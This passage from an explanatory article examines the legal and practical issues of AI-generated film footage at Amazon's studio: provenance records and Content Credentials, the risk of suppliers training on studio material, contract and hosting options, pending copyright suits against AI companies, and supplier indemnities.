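This would help with registration. The Copyright Office asks applicants to disclose more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material and to describe what people contributed. A studio normally has to register an American work before it can sue over it, and a knowingly false application can make the registration useless in court. Reconstructing who did what in 400 shots a year later would be slow and unreliable.

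The record could also help if another artist accused Amazon of copying, because it could show which reference pictures the team used and whether the team's design came first. But it could hurt Amazon if it contained a prompt that asked for someone else's character by name.

The studios suing Midjourney used prompts to produce the examples in their complaint. In June 2026, a court refused to make them hand over the prompts that hadn't produced any of those examples (Tushnet, 2026, *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used that didn’t*). Those prompts were written for a lawsuit, so a studio can't assume that its everyday production logs would also stay private.

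Even a perfect log wouldn't make prompting count as authorship. Allen could document 600 attempts, and the Copyright Office would still consider them only effort. Amazon also can't use Nara's record to learn which films an outside company trained its model on, unless that company supplies the information. Because Amazon keeps the record itself, an opponent may ask whether anyone could have changed it.

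Open standards address this last problem. The best known is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee Amazon joined in 2024. Software attaches a list of a file's sources and edits, then adds a digital signature calculated from the list and the file. If anyone alters either one, the signature no longer matches. The signature also shows who signed the list, but it doesn't prove that the list is accurate.

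Content Credentials also travel with the file, so another company's software can read them, but a screen recording or a conversion to another format can easily remove them. An invisible watermark in the picture can survive some of this. Nova Reel, the video generator Amazon is phasing out, added one, according to GeekWire. Amazon has not said whether Nara uses Content Credentials. A studio could keep its detailed log private and publish only a short signed summary with the finished episode.

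### How footage could reach another company's model

Suppose an artist sends three drawings of the fisherwoman to an outside video model and asks for a close-up. The supplier then has the drawings, the prompt and the new clip on its computers. If the contract allows it, the supplier can train its next model on all of this material. It can also record which of ten versions the artist kept, which is useful training data because it shows what a professional considers good. If the request goes through a service that passes requests on to several suppliers, the company running that service may also store the material.

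Three drawings among hundreds of millions of training clips would probably have little effect on a new model. The risk is greater for a character with thousands of pictures, or for a fine-tuning file, which may be only 28 megabytes but is enough to generate the character again. A stolen file could also spoil a release even if nobody trains a model on it.

Besides forbidding "training", a contract should cover the finished clips, the artists' choices and any subcontractors, and set a date for deleting everything. Private hosting gives stronger protection, because the model runs on computers that the studio controls and the supplier never receives the pictures. Amazon can host open models this way, and other models if their suppliers allow it.

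AWS offers a middle option through Bedrock, its service for using several companies' models. AWS stated in its public documentation in 2025 that Bedrock did not use customers' prompts or outputs to train AWS models or pass them to third parties, and that the models' suppliers could not see them. However, AWS could use material from some of its older services, including one that transcribes speech, to improve its technology unless the customer opted out.

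A video model from Luma was available on Bedrock at the time, but the names of Nara's outside models are not public, so nobody outside Amazon can look up which terms apply. A company as large as Amazon would probably negotiate its own terms.

Cheng's condition also refers to *other* models, so it doesn't cover Amazon's own. Amazon hasn't published the terms for creators in its fund, so it is unclear whether the company can use their drawings and clips to train models for other people's series.

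A studio would find it very hard to prove that a supplier had broken its promise. It could look for telltale designs in the supplier's next model, but any resemblance might be coincidental. The Midjourney case gives an idea of what reliable proof requires. Under an order of 29 September 2026, Midjourney must copy the image and video data behind versions 4 to 8 of its image model, and behind its video model, into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts. A named person must swear that nothing is missing, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). The studios got this order more than a year after the first of them sued. A studio could ask for a similar inspection right in its contract, though a supplier with many customers might refuse.

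None of these measures protects a film after its release. Anyone can record a trailer or a stream, and Amazon's contracts bind only the companies that signed them.

### Can others legally train on released films?

Whether Amazon can keep its films out of other models depends mostly on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. *AI Copyright* (Contreras, 2026) listed three decisions on AI training by the end of July 2026, all involving text. Thomson Reuters defeated Ross, a company that had trained a legal research tool on Thomson Reuters material, and Ross has appealed. In a case against Anthropic, the judge found that training on books was fair use but that building a library from pirated copies was not, and the parties settled. Meta won its case, although the judge thought such training would usually be unlawful and that the writers suing Meta had argued badly.

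According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026* (2026), judges were moving towards the view that training a general-purpose model is "highly transformative", which favours AI companies. The firm did not expect the question to be settled in 2026. A ruling for AI companies would reduce the legal risk to Nara's suppliers but let competitors train on MGM's films. A ruling against them would protect the films but might leave Nara without some of its models.

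Three YouTube creators are already suing Amazon, alleging that it evaded YouTube's technical protections to download millions of videos for Nova Reel. Amazon asked the court in June 2026 to dismiss the case, arguing that the creators' claims were "entirely speculative" because they had not connected the company to certain datasets, according to Law360's *Ted Entertainment Inc et al v. Amazon.com Inc* (2026). The creators filed a new version of the complaint by early July, according to Mealey's' *Content Creators Claim Amazon Evaded YouTube’s Copyright Protection Measures* (2026).

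The YouTubers' suit relies on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Amazon could use the same law against a company that broke Prime Video's encryption to collect films. A win for the YouTubers could therefore hurt Amazon as an AI developer but help it as a studio.

### The studios' own lawsuits

*Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a map by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, shows 139 US copyright suits against AI companies as of the end of August 2026. The most relevant to Amazon are those by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros., because they involve image and video generators. Amazon isn't a plaintiff, though it has belonged to the Motion Picture Association since 2024.

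Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and the court later added Warner's case to theirs. The studios object to Midjourney's training but focus more on its output, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*. That focus may help them avoid the fair-use rulings on training, since a company could train lawfully and still infringe by selling pictures of Darth Vader.

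In July 2026, Midjourney asked for judgment on the claim that it contributes to its users' infringement, arguing that a service isn't liable merely because some customers misuse it. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that the studios accuse Midjourney of misreading the Supreme Court's March ruling on internet providers, which they say still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement. PayAuthors listed the motion as undecided in mid-October. A win for Midjourney would narrow the case but not end it, because the studios also accuse the company of infringing directly.

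The same studios are suing MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo. In May 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the case, including the claims about training and about "near perfect likenesses" of the studios' characters, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026). At this stage the judge decided only that the accusations were plausible.

ByteDance instead signed a memorandum of understanding with the MPA in August 2026 to protect Hollywood's intellectual property, *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs* reported (Chen, 2026). The MPA had sent it a cease-and-desist letter that February over Seedance and its image generator, Seedream, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). Memorandums of understanding often aren't binding, and filtering a model's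 output doesn't remove a film from a model already trained on it.

Hollywood's own use of AI complicates the studios' position. The Art Newspaper (2026) reports that Midjourney demanded that the studios disclose how they use AI, lost most of that dispute in June 2026 and asked for a review. The court allowed limited questions on subjects such as market harm and technical safeguards, according to *AI Copyright Showdown* by the law firm Shumaker. If Amazon sued over the MGM library, it could expect similar questions about Nara.

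### What a studio risks by using these models

*House of David* used Midjourney and Runway, two of the tools now in dispute. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* reports that a car photography company is suing Runway and others over at least 100,000 pictures it says they used to train image generators. Using these tools doesn't make the series unlawful. The natural target for claims about training is the company that trained the model, since a customer who only sent it requests didn't copy the training pictures.

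Private hosting is the safest arrangement for secrecy, but it could carry more copyright risk. Some copyright owners argue that a model able to reproduce a work contains a copy of it. If an American court agreed, a studio that kept the model on its own computers might hold an infringing copy, while one that used it over the internet would not.

A studio can be directly liable if it puts a generated monster on screen that looks too much like somebody else's, even if no one on the production noticed the resemblance. The owner still has to show that the two are similar enough. A freelance artist who accused the publisher Hachette of using AI to base book covers on his art failed to show this, and a judge dismissed his claims for now, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. Having staff check generated shots for familiar characters therefore helps, but they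 can't recognise every obscure illustration in a model's training data.

Studios can ask suppliers for an indemnity, a promise to pay if somebody sues over the output, but its value depends on its cap and exclusions. Suppose a studio pays a startup $300,000 a year and the contract caps the indemnity at one year's fees. If a court delays a series at a cost of $5 million, the studio recovers at most 6% of its loss, and perhaps nothing if the startup is bankrupt. Suppliers also commonly exclude cases where the customer uploaded infringing material or fine-tuned the model.

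Under its published terms in 2025, AWS offered to indemnify customers for the output of Amazon's own generative models, but not for other companies' models on its service. For Amazon MGM Studios, a payment from AWS would only move money within Amazon. The indemnity would matter much more to an outside producer such as BuzzFeed. Amazon has not said who would pay if someone sued over *Cupcake & Friends*.
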